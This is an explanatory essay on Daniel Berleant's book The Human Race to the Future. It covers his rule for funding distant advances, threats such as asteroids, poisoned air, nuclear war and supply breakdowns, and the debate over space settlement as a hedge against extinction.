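# Daniel Berleant on Threats to Humanity's Survival and Space Settlement as a Hedge

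## Berleant's book and its approach to the distant future

Daniel Berleant, a professor of information science at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, wrote *The Human Race to the Future*, a popular book on what may happen to humanity between now and the very distant future. Some chapters cover disasters that could kill most or all people, and others cover settling Mars and other places beyond Earth, which might allow some people to survive such a disaster here. Berleant approaches these subjects as a forecaster with a computing background, and much of the work concerns when things are likely to happen and what is therefore worth doing now.

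According to Berleant's online curriculum vitae, they studied computer science at MIT, worked in the artificial intelligence group of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1989, and earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 1991. Much of Berleant's early research was on calculation under uncertainty, such as bounding the time until a two-part system fails. Berleant has taught courses on the future of computing since the 1990s. According to the guidelines for the current course, "Information, Computing and the Future", its aims include learning to extrapolate from the past and present. Berleant's journal articles since 2020 cover forecasting methods, satellite lifespans, health care and chatbots, but none is about a threat to human survival.

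The Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit, published the book in May 2013. The foundation announced it as its first book and described its own purpose as encouraging scientific progress while helping humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies (Lifeboat Foundation, 2013). A 2014 edition followed, then a third in December 2015 (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015) and a fourth in 2020. This section draws on Berleant's posts and course notes, the publisher's announcements and, for the book's contents, a review by the writer Harry J. Bentham, whose page numbers refer to the 2014 edition.

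The book has more than thirty chapters and covers the current century to what the publisher calls "nearly eternity". Most chapters end with a section on what individuals, nations or other groups, or the whole world can do about the future described. Six chapters relate to survival and settlement: "Deconstructing Nonproliferation" (13), "Space Empire" (14), "Warm, Poison Planet" (17), "Teeming Cities of Mars" (21), "Big Ice" (22) and "Asteroid Apocalypse" (25).

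The page references in Bentham's *Book Review*, on the site of the book's publisher, the Lifeboat Foundation, give a rough idea of how much space each topic gets. Bentham cites about thirty pages on colonizing the solar system, six on asteroid impact, six on nuclear proliferation and five on hydrogen sulfide poisoning the air. Settlement therefore seems to get more space than those three dangers combined. Bentham also remarks that some of the science, such as that on future ice ages, is "not immediately relevant in our lives and politics". A book with this range needs a criterion for which distant matters deserve attention and money today.

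### Three terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose teaching notes, *W3 Existential risk 1*, use his definition and give a very large natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, as the clearest case.

A civilizational risk is a risk that organized society collapses while some people survive and might rebuild. Berleant's class notes *Prediction vs. Intervention* (2010) discuss an example from *Earth 2100*, an ABC television program in which global warming, together with disease, rising seas and poverty, leads to the collapse of governments and the loss of technology. Berleant tells the class that this is the worst case and that it probably won't be that bad.

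Berleant does not always keep the two terms apart. Another set of class notes, *Spoil Sports of the Prediction Game* (2012), introduces the collapse of societies as "another kind of existential problem" and takes its cases from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, including the Norse colony in Greenland, which disappeared while humanity as a whole carried on. According to Diamond, societies fail because they do not foresee a problem, do not notice it while it is happening, notice it but do not try to solve it, or try and do not succeed. Berleant reports Diamond's judgment that not trying is the most common of these failures, often because it benefits an influential few. If that is right, the recommendations that end the chapters of Berleant's book are at least aimed at the most common failure.

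A hedge limits the loss from a disaster without making the disaster less likely. For example, a copy of one's files in another building is a hedge against fire. Berleant has used a similar image for space. The 2009 class schedule, on the page headed *Delphi Methods* (2009), gives two sessions to "Backup plan for homo sapiens: space adventure". A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre likewise classes refuges in space as an improvement in resilience rather than a way of avoiding the risk. A spacecraft that pushed an asteroid off course would prevent the disaster, while a town on Mars would not protect the people in the asteroid's path.

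### When an advance deserves public money

In September 2010, Berleant gave a rule for spending in the last part of "New Plant Paradigms," a series on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. The book has a chapter of the same title. The post describes plants that genetic engineers might one day create: trees that generate electricity, desert plants that absorb water vapor from the air, and plants that could make Mars habitable. Terraforming means changing a planet or region so that Earth life can live there, and Berleant calls doing it with plants phyto-terraforming.

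Under the heading "Recommendations", Berleant asks when such things are likely to arrive. If they are thousands or millions of years away, Berleant sees "not much point in devoting precious national funds" to bringing them about. If they could arrive within the reader's lifetime, it might be worth paying to speed them up. To estimate the date, one measures how fast the technology has advanced and projects that rate forward. Berleant's model for this is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

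The arithmetic appears in class notes from the same year, *IFSC 4399/5399 Information, the future and fun things like that* (2010). A quantity that grows by a steady percentage has a doubling time, the time in which it becomes twice as large. If it starts at f₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

f(t) = f₀ × 2^(t/T)

To illustrate this, Berleant had students imagine a self-sustaining colony of 100 people on Mars and estimate how long it would take to fill the planet. Mars has about 145 million square kilometers of surface, close to Earth's 149 million of dry land. The students chose the growth rate and the planet's capacity. If Mars could hold eight billion people, the colony would fill it in about 920 years at 2 percent annual growth, or about 1,830 years at 1 percent.

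That spread is a problem for the rule, because a difference of one percentage point, well within the error of most measured trends, moves the date by nine centuries and could move a project across Berleant's line. The line is vague too, since Berleant contrasts the lifetimes of readers and their grandchildren with "thousands or millions of years" but does not address an advance that looks three hundred years off. It is also unclear which curve to extend. According to the same notes, steady growth eventually levels off into an S-curve, and each simple curve approximates a small piece of a more complicated one. Someone in the steep middle of an S-curve sees what looks like exponential growth, and may predict a date for an advance that will never happen.

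Another problem is that the date of an advance depends partly on how much is spent on it. Berleant wants to know when an advance will come in order to decide whether to fund it, but past rates of progress already reflect past funding. Unfunded technologies will look slow to develop, and they will stay slow if the rule denies them funding for that reason. I doubt this defeats the rule, since it only has to separate near advances from extremely remote ones, but a forecast of slow progress should not be enough by itself to rule out funding.

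The rule also leaves room for research toward a remote goal, since the early steps can be useful sooner. In the post's example, researchers spliced genes from *Pyrococcus furiosus*, a microbe that thrives near the boiling point of water, into a small laboratory plant, which became much more resistant to heat and drought. Berleant presents this as a first step toward plants for Mars, while conceding that plants there would need to tolerate cold. Drought-resistant plants would be valuable in deserts on Earth long before anyone terraformed Mars, so the work could justify its funding even if the Martian goal could not. The rule also covers only public money. Berleant separately recommends that governments make it cheaper to win approval for engineered crops, which at the time cost applicants many millions of dollars in many countries.

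### How far prediction reaches

In the classroom, Berleant is more cautious about forecasting than the rule might suggest. *Spoil Sports of the Prediction Game* lists reasons why predictions fail. Small disturbances grow until they make a forecast useless, which limits weather forecasts to two or three weeks. Outside influences can also make a prediction wrong. A fast enough computer might work out where every ball on a pool table will go and still be wrong because somebody bumps the table. Trend lines for technology have the same weakness, since a war or a pandemic would greatly disrupt them.

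Recommendations raise a harder problem, because they require a forecast of what an action will change. Berleant's laboratory studied this with a weather model called MM5. Dongping Xu, then a graduate student, ran the model before and after inserting a software bug, and repeated this for many bugs to find the average change in the forecast. Xu then did the same for the model's sensitivity, the change in the predicted weather divided by a tiny change in the starting conditions, which one would need to know before trying to modify the weather. Berleant reports in *Prediction vs. Intervention* that the bugs affected the forecasts considerably less than the estimates of what an intervention would do.

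This was one weather model, and extending it to societies is only an analogy. Berleant extends it less far, asking the class whether anyone can tell how much change is needed to deal with global warming. The same doubt applies to advice about the far future, including Berleant's own.

### Dangers without a due date

Berleant wrote the spending rule for advances. Threats compete for the same money, but the rule is harder to apply to them. An advance built up through steady progress has something like an arrival date, while many disasters have only a yearly chance of happening. The astronomer Martin Rees observed in the New Statesman (2014) that the annual risk from asteroids is the same for us as it was for the Neanderthals or the dinosaurs, so a long quiet period does not bring the next impact closer.

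If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, the chance that it happens within the next century is about one in 10,000. No later year is more likely than next year to be the year it first happens. The average wait is a million years, and someone who mistook that average for a date would group the disaster with the most remote of Berleant's plants and spend nothing on it.

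In notes on what they call the care horizon, Berleant applies financial discounting to the human race. At 2 percent interest, $100 due in 233 years is worth just under a dollar today. Berleant values humanity's existence first at $100 quadrillion, based on the value that courts and economists place on a life, and then at a dollar for every atom in the known universe. Even at the higher figure, humanity's existence a million years from now has a present value too small for a spreadsheet to display. They conclude that standard economics gives "no good financial reason to care" whether humanity exists by then. The tone is playful, and Berleant imagines a listener who calls the argument sophistry, so it would be a mistake to read it as settled advice.

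Discounting has a very different effect on a yearly chance. If p is the chance each year, L the loss and r the interest rate, the present value of the expected loss is

p × L / (r + p)

With p at one in a million, r at 2 percent and L at Berleant's $100 quadrillion, this comes to about $5 trillion. Half of that comes from the chance that the disaster happens in the next 35 years. The same loss with a fixed date a million years away would be worth effectively nothing. The $5 trillion is not an estimate of what anyone should spend, because the probability is invented, Berleant offers the $100 quadrillion as a maximum, and a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth only a tenth as much. Still, an insurer would price the danger the same way, by probability and size of loss, without needing to know when the disaster will happen.

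Officials sometimes talk about threats as if they had a known date. *Heaven Can't Wait*, a critique of planetary defense policy by the philosopher Joel Marks (2015), opens with testimony from 2013 in which NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, said that impacts were not something to worry about "in the near term". This way of speaking is partly justified for asteroids, because once astronomers have tracked an object well enough, they can often say whether it will hit Earth in the next century. Impacts from undiscovered objects remain a matter of chance, and no comparable tracking can predict a war or a new disease.

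Berleant's rule is still useful here, because the remedies are themselves advances. Past progress may give a rough idea of how long it will take to build a settlement that could survive without Earth, and Berleant's later studies of spacecraft address this question. The risk of waiting depends on how likely the disaster is each year. If a remedy is a thousand years away, a disaster with a yearly chance of one in a million has about a 0.1 percent chance of coming first. With a yearly chance of one in a thousand, the figure is 63 percent.

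## The threats: impacts, poisoned air, nuclear weapons, disease and fragile systems

In a 2013 Vice interview, *When Are We Going to Finally Colonize Space?*, Berleant recommended settling other planets in case something goes "terribly wrong" on Earth. Berleant's only example was the sun exploding, which astronomers do not expect because the sun is too small to become a supernova. *The Human Race to the Future* includes more plausible threats: asteroids, poisonous gas from the oceans, ice ages, nuclear weapons, global warming and breakdowns in the supply of power and food.

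In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom judged that a comet or asteroid large enough to destroy the species was probably the only significant existential risk humanity faced before the middle of the twentieth century.

### Asteroids and comets

Bentham's review lists a giant asteroid impact among the disasters in the book that might make people leave Earth in the long term. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, estimates that an asteroid would have to be about 100 kilometers across to end humanity. A 10-kilometer asteroid, roughly the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would threaten large populations but leave places where people could survive.

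At a given speed and density, an asteroid's impact energy grows with the cube of its diameter. At 30 kilometers per second, a 100-kilometer asteroid would deliver about 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules, a thousand times as much as a 10-kilometer one. It would dig a crater about 1,000 kilometers wide, and within a minute a fireball would burn almost everything up to 4,800 kilometers away. Debris would then fall worldwide. Hot rock vapor would surround the planet, the top 200 meters of the oceans would boil, and temperatures would rise by as much as several hundred degrees. Fine dust would keep the surface dark for years, perhaps decades, so plants could not grow back. Salotti considers human extinction highly probable in this case, though not certain.

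Salotti estimates from the craters on the Moon and the asteroids near Earth that the chance of such an impact in the next billion years is 3 to 30 percent. The chance in the next century is far lower than that long-term rate implies, because the largest asteroid that comes near Earth's orbit, Ganymed, is only 35 kilometers across, and a giant one from farther out would usually need millions of years to drift onto a dangerous path. Most of the remaining risk comes from comets and Centaurs, icy bodies that orbit among the outer planets. Salotti puts the chance of a giant comet hitting Earth in the next hundred years at 2.2 in a trillion, and the chance for a giant Centaur at no more than 6.9 in a trillion. The comet figure is very approximate and assumes that one or two giant comets cross Earth's orbit, each returning about every 165,000 years with a 2.4-in-a-billion chance of a hit on each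 return.

Astronomers can now see that none of the largest asteroids is on its way to Earth, so Martin Rees's remark that the yearly risk is the same for us as for the dinosaurs does not quite hold for asteroids of that size. If humanity's existence is worth Berleant's figure of $100 quadrillion and the interest rate is 2 percent, the remaining risk has a present value of less than $500,000.

Smaller impacts are much more common and threaten civilization rather than the species. According to IFLScience's *Medium sized asteroid impact would darken sky and freeze world*, dust and soot could darken the sky for six to ten years. In the worst case, the sky would dim by 70 percent for the first year or two and surface temperatures would fall by an average of 8°C, so harvests would probably fail even in countries far from the crater.

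Astronomers have found most of the very large near-Earth asteroids. Salotti uses a formula that puts the number wider than 10 kilometers at about five, and the catalog contains four. The search for smaller ones continues. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Impact*, a teaching page on asteroid detection, the Pan-STARRS survey in Hawaii has observed full-time since 2010 and can detect objects 100 times fainter than other programs.

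NASA has also shown that it can move a small asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 meters wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. A 100-kilometer asteroid would have hundreds of millions of times the mass, and Salotti thinks that even a global effort to deflect one would probably fail. The options include setting off explosions beside it, ejecting rock from its surface to push it the other way, and knocking a smaller asteroid into it. Shifting it by the width of the Earth would avoid the first collision, but later passes would be reasonably safe only with a margin of about a million kilometers. But Salotti expects roughly a thousand years of warning for a giant asteroid, though very little for a comet.

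The explosions would almost certainly have to be nuclear, which creates a danger of its own. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* mainly recommends that people planning asteroid defenses also consider the risk of war. For the giant asteroids, at least, a thousand years of warning means that nobody needs to keep nuclear weapons today to defend against them.

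### Poisoned air and ice ages

The chapter "Warm, Poison Planet" is about hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that smells of rotten eggs. The paleontologist Peter Ward thinks that microbes, rather than asteroids or comets, caused most of the mass extinctions in Earth's history, and that many of the deaths were from this gas.

Scientific American's *Paleontologist Peter Ward's "Medea hypothesis"* describes how global warming can lead to poisoned air. Greenhouse gases from geological sources such as volcanoes warm the planet until the poles are no longer cold and differ little in temperature from the tropics. The oceans then stop mixing, and oxygen no longer gets below the top layer. Bacteria that live without oxygen thrive in the water beneath and produce hydrogen sulfide. Eventually enough of this gas reaches the air to poison living things directly and destroy the ozone layer, which protects life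 from the sun's ultraviolet light.

Such an event might threaten extinction, since the whole world shares one atmosphere, but it is unclear whether human emissions could start it. *Sir Gavin and the green sky*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether Ward's mechanism makes climate change an existential risk, but its author labels the post "crank reportage". In *Climate Change for the Impatient*, which is mainly about nuclear war, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) puts warming at about 3 to 5°C by 2100 without major steps to prevent it. That much warming would still leave the poles far colder than the tropics. If Ward is right about the mechanism, the danger lies in warming that continues for a very long time after this century.

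In *The Human Race to the Future*, a set of blog notes on the fourth edition, lvwarren quotes Berleant's statement that the runaway greenhouse effect on Venus "is not a concern here on Earth". The blogger, who worked on NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, disagrees, pointing out that carbon dioxide levels have risen by 25 percent in one lifetime. Berleant can still consistently take hydrogen sulfide seriously, because Ward's scenario requires far less heat than the roughly 460°C at the surface of Venus.

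"Big Ice" is about the opposite danger, a new ice age. During the last one, 20,000 years ago, Earth was about 5°C colder, and people with stone tools lived through it. Another would at most threaten civilization. It would ruin much farmland and bury some northern cities, but ice sheets take thousands of years to grow, so people would have time to move.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear war could cool the planet much faster. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and rain could not wash it out. Using climate models by Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Tegmark puts the cooling after a war between the United States and Russia at 7°C, more than in the last ice age, with the cold lasting about a decade. According to the summary of a paper on alternative foods on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page *The Ethics of Outer Space*, in extreme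 but possible cases nobody anywhere could grow crops for several years.

Many countries would probably collapse in those years. But humanity would die out only if every group with stored food, or a way to produce food without much sun, died before the light returned. On this evidence, nuclear war is mainly a risk to civilization, although a collapse on that scale might leave the survivors exposed to other dangers.

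Berleant's chapter on the subject deals with the spread of the weapons to more countries. One passage, which lvwarren discusses at some length, measures the danger by counting possible attacks. If 10 countries have nuclear weapons and 200 do not, each of the 10 could attack each of the 200, which makes 2,000 pairs of attacker and victim. With n nuclear countries out of N in all, the count is

n × (N − n)

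If 20 of 210 countries had nuclear weapons, there would be 3,800 pairs of one nuclear and one non-nuclear country. The count peaks when half of all countries have the weapons, then falls to zero when every country does. lvwarren objects that nuclear countries can also attack each other, even if that would be unwise. Counting those attacks gives n × (N − 1), where n is the number of nuclear countries and N is the total number of countries. This count doubles when n doubles and keeps rising until every country has the weapons. lvwarren then averages the two counts, reasoning that reality usually lies between extremes.

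The objection matters more than the compromise suggests. Berleant's count leaves out attacks by one nuclear country on another, so it gives no weight to a war between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and Russia, which is the war Tegmark describes. Leaving out such wars makes sense only if mutual deterrence is completely reliable, and Berleant does not seem to believe it is. In a discussion of robot soldiers in the chapter on artificial intelligence, Berleant calls protection through mutual assured destruction a "seductive doctrine". Both counts also treat every pair of countries as equally dangerous, so a French attack on Fiji counts as much as any other attack.

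As a refinement, Berleant suggests counting a country's steps toward nuclear weapons as a fraction of full membership. Berleant mentions Cuba, which had no bomb of its own but hosted Soviet missiles in 1962, when the world came close to nuclear war.

The chapter recommends studying why countries want nuclear weapons, so that others can reduce the incentives. According to Bentham, Berleant considers it "downright dangerous" to assume that researchers have already done enough of this. The advice is sensible because governments may want the bomb for different reasons, such as deterring an invasion, gaining prestige or satisfying their own generals, and a promise of military protection would do little to dissuade one that mainly wants prestige. Bentham goes further and argues that hostility toward developing countries with nuclear programs makes the world more dangerous, but that appears to be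 the reviewer's own view. The same research would also be worth doing on the countries that already have large arsenals, since they could do the most damage.

### Warming, food and fuel

Global warming also threatens civilization well before it threatens the species. Part of the danger comes from tipping elements, parts of the climate system such as the Amazon rainforest where change can sustain itself once warming passes a certain point. Climate scientists have assessed 16 of these, and six are highly likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming.

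According to Bentham, Berleant's remedy is longer-term politics in which countries practice "synergistic cooperation" instead of "narrow national self-interest". This is hard to dispute, but it mostly restates the problem. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, so it has a self-interested reason to let others go first. Cooperation would need some way of changing that incentive, such as a treaty with penalties or a clean technology cheap enough that countries would adopt it without a treaty.

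The book is more concrete about food. Berleant writes that it takes about ten units of feed to produce one of meat. Berleant concedes that a one-to-one ratio may be impossible, but sees room for "vast improvement" and hopes that artificial meat will eventually become cheaper than conventional meat. In a later chapter, Berleant even considers altering human genes so that people use food more efficiently.

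Berleant worries more about fuel. Five years without gasoline, they write, would "transform and weaken society if not destroy it completely". According to their publication list, Berleant and a doctoral student, Yusuf Yiliyasi, presented work in 2010 and 2011 on the quality of the world's data on oil reserves. Nobody can say how close a shortage is without knowing how much oil is left. A gradual decline would be much less dangerous than a sudden loss, because people could switch to other energy sources as prices rose.

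### Disease and the supply of cities

Little of what Berleant has published online treats pandemics as a direct threat to human survival. Their models of the HIV epidemic in the 1990s were epidemiological work intended to help manage it. Bentham's review raises the possibility of dangerous synthetic microbes but notes that the book does not cover synthetic biology. The book's own biological warning is that engineered plants might become "superweeds that overrun the world".

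The book also treats disease as a danger to supplies. A deadly infection in a city might scare away the truck drivers who bring its food. A city still free of the disease would face what Berleant calls "an impossible dilemma", needing to let supplies in while keeping the infection out. lvwarren suggests that drivers could drop their trailers at the edge of town and leave without getting out of their cabs. Covid-19 was a partial test of the danger to supplies. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, or roughly one person in 500, and most cities still had food. A disease that killed a much larger share of the people it infected could affect drivers very differently.

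In *From Highly Centralized to Highly Decentralized Societies*, the slides for a talk at a futurists' conference in Chicago, Berleant (2013) lists disease, computer viruses, damaged roads and bandits among the things that could stop the trucks. The book adds that malicious software could drive machinery beyond its design limits until it breaks, as the Stuxnet worm did to equipment in Iran's nuclear program. The underlying weakness in each case is that a few large farms, refineries and power stations supply people who live far away.

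Solar storms are a natural example. When a burst of charged particles from the sun disturbs Earth's magnetic field, it drives currents through long power lines, which can trip the grid or damage its transformers. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. Satellites can sometimes give about a day's warning. A storm strong enough to destroy many large transformers could still leave whole regions without power for months, because replacements take a long time to build.

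### Producing power and food locally

Berleant's answer is decentralization, the most detailed of the remedies proposed for Earth. Households would get electricity from solar panels and store some of it in their car batteries. In an emergency, a household could run an extension cord from the house next door. People could make ethanol for fuel, or biogas from rotting waste. Burning wood or trash could power a Stirling engine, which runs on any outside source of heat. Berleant admits that people who drive a fair amount might not get enough electricity from their own panels.

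Growing food takes more work, and Berleant points out in the talk that most people want a regular job, so he would have robots do it. The slides start with machines that existed in 2013, such as robot lawnmowers, which do one thing to one crop, and the Lettuce Bot, which thins a field and kills weeds. The next step would be a robot that could tend many crops. One household might raise broccoli and another raspberries, and they could trade. lvwarren accepts that farm robots would be useful but thinks they would work best on regional farms.

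This plan draws on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory of why societies fall. Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each increase in complexity brings less benefit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects technological change to keep accelerating. Berleant sees no direct contradiction, because Kurzweil describes change as a function of time and Tainter as a function of complexity. But complexity has grown over time, so the two effects oppose each other, and in the slides Berleant does not settle which is stronger. He concludes that "prudent risk management" favors decentralizing where possible, which would make society less complex and protect people if it deteriorated anyway.

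How much protection this gives depends on the disaster. Local power works well against a solar storm because the damaging currents build up in long power lines, not in house wiring. But the equipment has to be able to run without the grid, and many home solar systems switch off automatically in a blackout. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would be worse because it also produces a much faster pulse that can damage small electronics, possibly including the solar panels' controls and the farm robots.

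Berleant also overstates the safety of local food. One of his slides contrasts the "risk of disruption" in long-distance transport with "no risk" when people grow food nearby. But a town that relies on its own fields goes hungry when the harvest fails, unless trucks bring food from elsewhere, as they do today. Some long-distance trade would therefore have to continue. Neither gardens nor trade would help much after a large impact or a nuclear war, because the sky would be dark everywhere at once, and crops and solar panels both need sunlight. Stored food and ways of producing food without sunlight would be more useful in those disasters.

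Equipment also wears out. Berleant observes in the chapter on artificial intelligence that it takes "a sizeable community of skilled humans" to make even a pencil, and that a computer is far more complex. Solar panels and farm robots come from some of the most centralized industries in the world. A town with them would do well in a blackout lasting weeks or months, but in one lasting decades it would need people nearby who could make replacements.

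## Space settlement as a hedge: the argument and its critics

Local power and food would not help in a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. To guard against such a disaster, Berleant told Vice in 2013, people should also live on other worlds, because then "we've hedged our bets". Berleant added that the more celestial bodies people inhabit, the better. Berleant claims only that something might go wrong; Vice wrote the interview's opening statement that Earth is doomed.

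Berleant also concedes that while a ship might carry a few people to start a colony, moving millions to relieve Earth's population problem would be "really tough". A settlement would therefore be a hedge against extinction, not a way to evacuate Earth. If a disaster sterilized Earth, nearly everyone alive would die, so Berleant's "we would survive" refers to the species.

Some writers object to that "we". Konrad Szocik asks of space settlements, "A refuge for whom?", and James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues point out that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants. In *We the Living*, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) replies that we should first ask whether the refuge would work, as we would with a lifeboat. He compares the critics to someone in 1970s Chicago who saw no benefit to humanity in eradicating smallpox abroad. That comparison is weak, because eradication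 also protected people in Chicago, while a town on Mars would do nothing for those who stayed on Earth. The lifeboat comparison is better, since people can want some passengers to survive without expecting a seat themselves.

The argument for settlement as a hedge has four premises:

- Earth could suffer a disaster that nobody there survives.
- People in a settlement elsewhere would escape it.
- The settlement could carry on without Earth.
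- Founding it would not create dangers as great as those it guards against.

Berleant did not present the argument this way. The critics discussed here address the general argument, usually as made by better-known advocates such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, not Berleant's version.

### Which disasters a settlement would escape

Most of the dangers in Berleant's book would probably leave survivors on Earth. The clearest natural exception is a giant asteroid or comet, but by Salotti's figures the chance of one hitting in the next century is less than one in 100 billion. The case for a hedge therefore has to rest on risks over much longer periods, or on dangers that people create.

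Whether a settlement would escape depends on where it is:

| Disaster | Settlement on Mars | Settlement around another star |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid hits Earth | Escapes | Escapes |
| Poisoned air or nuclear winter on Earth | Escapes | Escapes |
| Pandemic on Earth | Escapes if nobody brings the disease | Escapes if nobody brings the disease |
| Gamma-ray burst near the solar system | At risk without heavy shielding | Escapes if far enough away |
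| Loss of the sun | Dies with Earth | Escapes |
| Vacuum collapse | Dies with Earth | Dies later |

The one disaster Berleant named as an example, the sun exploding, would also affect the moon and Mars. Berleant proposed colonies on "distant planets" for that case, but added that the moon or Mars would be much easier to settle. Those easier settlements would not protect humanity from the explosion. This matters little in practice, because the sun will not explode. It will instead make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, and under Berleant's spending rule, a date that remote does not justify spending public money now.

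A space settlement's design can protect its people, as can its distance from Earth. *Dark Skies*, Roy's (2020) review of a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, discusses gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from space that could destroy the ozone layer of Earth and of any terraformed planet. Roy expects a heavily shielded settlement in open space to fare better than a planet because it has no ozone layer to lose. Its people might then help restore Earth.

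The last row of the table is speculative. Some physicists think empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, a bubble of the more stable state could spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so no number of settlements would help.

### How much protection each new settlement adds

Invented numbers can illustrate Berleant's remark that more inhabited bodies are better. If people lived in three settlements, counting Earth as one, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of all three dying out in that century would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

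Now add a common-cause risk, a danger that could destroy several settlements at once, so that having more of them gives little protection. If c is the chance of a common-cause disaster that destroys them all, p the independent chance for each settlement and n the number of settlements, the chance of losing everyone is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With c at 0.1 percent, the total risk for three settlements is about 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher than before. The total would be 1.1 percent with one settlement and 0.11 percent with two. A third would lower it only to 0.1001 percent, and later ones would barely reduce it further.

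If the two settlements beyond Earth depended on supplies from Earth, Earth's own 1 percent risk would also become a common-cause risk. The total risk would rise back to at least 1.1 percent, no lower than it would be without the settlements.

More settlements might even increase the danger. A reader commenting on a forum post by Matthew Rendall, discussed below, argues that each new colony is another place where somebody might invent a weapon or machine that destroys all the others. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1 percent chance per century of doing so. The chance of losing everyone is then 1.1 percent with one settlement, 0.21 percent with two, 0.3 percent with three and 1.2 percent with twelve. Two settlements would be safest, and twelve would be slightly worse than Earth alone. These figures are guesses, but they show that adding settlements keeps reducing the danger only if new ones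 seldom endanger the old ones.

### Carrying on without Earth

A self-sufficient space settlement is one that could survive indefinitely without supplies from Earth. Berleant's classroom exercise assumed a settlement of 100 people. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, who wrote *A City on Mars* (2023), think it would need far more. They began the book as enthusiasts and changed their thesis about two years into the research.

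In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Zach Weinersmith estimates that a Mars settlement able to outlive Earth would need about a million people, and possibly many times more. Making advanced microchips, for example, takes a world economy of billions of people and a great deal of water, which is scarce on Mars. Chips are also so light that one large rocket could carry a huge supply, so settlers would always find it cheaper to import them than to learn to make them. A prosperous Mars could therefore keep depending on Earth for a very long time. Berleant similarly observes that even making a pencil takes many skilled people.

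A settlement also needs children who grow up healthy enough to have children of their own. Nobody knows whether they would in Martian gravity, which is about two-fifths of Earth's. Nearly all the medical evidence comes from adults on space stations, where people are effectively weightless, and no one has stayed in space longer than 437 days. Roy adds that settlements would probably have to keep importing plants, animals and microbes from Earth to renew their living systems.

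The Weinersmiths also doubt that Mars would be the better place after a disaster. In a line quoted in Wikipedia's article on *A City on Mars*, they write that an Earth with climate change, nuclear war, zombies and werewolves would still be far better than Mars. Zach Weinersmith says that anyone who wanted a group of people to survive the next century should "dig a hole or put a city underwater", and he would give space settlement roughly none of the budget.

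This seems right for nuclear winter or a pandemic, since people in a shelter would have air, water and normal gravity, and could eventually go back outside. It is less convincing for a giant impact, which a settlement on Mars could survive and a shelter on Earth might not. But such an impact is far less likely this century than nuclear winter or a pandemic.

Skran (2024) defends settlement against its critics in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, published in a journal of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes settlement. Skran calls the idea of a near-term backup a "straw man" that hardly anyone besides Musk defends. Skran's own case for hurrying is that no one knows how long humanity will remain able to settle space. Hurrying makes no difference if that time is very short, because people die out anyway, or if it is very long,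 because they survive even at a slow pace. In between, they survive only if they push hard now, so Skran concludes that pushing is sometimes better and never worse.

This argument works only if pushing for settlement takes no money from other uses and does no harm. Money spent on rockets could have paid for shelters or disease surveillance, which might lengthen the time available. If settlement makes war more likely, hurrying could shorten that time. Skran also counts as "extinction" some futures in which people live on contentedly but lose interest in space. Those futures would be a loss to someone who values settlement for its own sake, but they would not make a hedge against human extinction more urgent.

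The two sides are closer on timing than the tone of the dispute suggests. Skran expects a self-supporting civilization in space to take centuries and says that "only then" will the chances of species survival materially improve. Zach Weinersmith grants a long-run argument that the couple call "the cathedral of survival", which holds that a second reserve of humanity would be worth having eventually and that a project that takes generations has to start somewhere. The two sides still disagree about whether the first steps should be settlements or research.

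Another reader of Rendall's post suggests that a colony would add some security even if it weren't fully self-sufficient, as long as it could outlast a temporary disaster on Earth and then send people back. Ten years of stored microchips would cover a nuclear winter. The colony would also need a working spacecraft and a way to land without help from the ground, but those are far easier to provide than a chip industry.

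### Whether settlement would make war more likely

Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, argues in "Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space" (*Nautilus*, 2018) that the risk of extinction could rise as people spread through space. Natural selection and deliberate changes to bodies and brains would turn the settlers of different worlds into different species, with cultures and perhaps languages that the others could not understand. They would have little reason to trust each other. Each would arm in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everybody wants peace.

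Governments and deterrence limit such conflicts on Earth, but Torres doubts that either would work between the stars. A message to a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80, so no central government could respond to a war in time. Deterrence requires knowing who attacked, which would be hard with many civilizations within range. A civilization that could not rely on deterrence might strike first out of fear.

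Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, answers that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement as one. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours. Between neighboring stars they take years or decades, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires. Only settlement across the galaxy or beyond would involve delays long enough to produce much of what Torres fears. Attackers crossing interstellar space would also be severely disadvantaged in supplies and reconnaissance, and if they wanted resources, they could go to billions of undefended stars instead. People who modify themselves would also diverge on Earth, where their enemies are much easier to reach.

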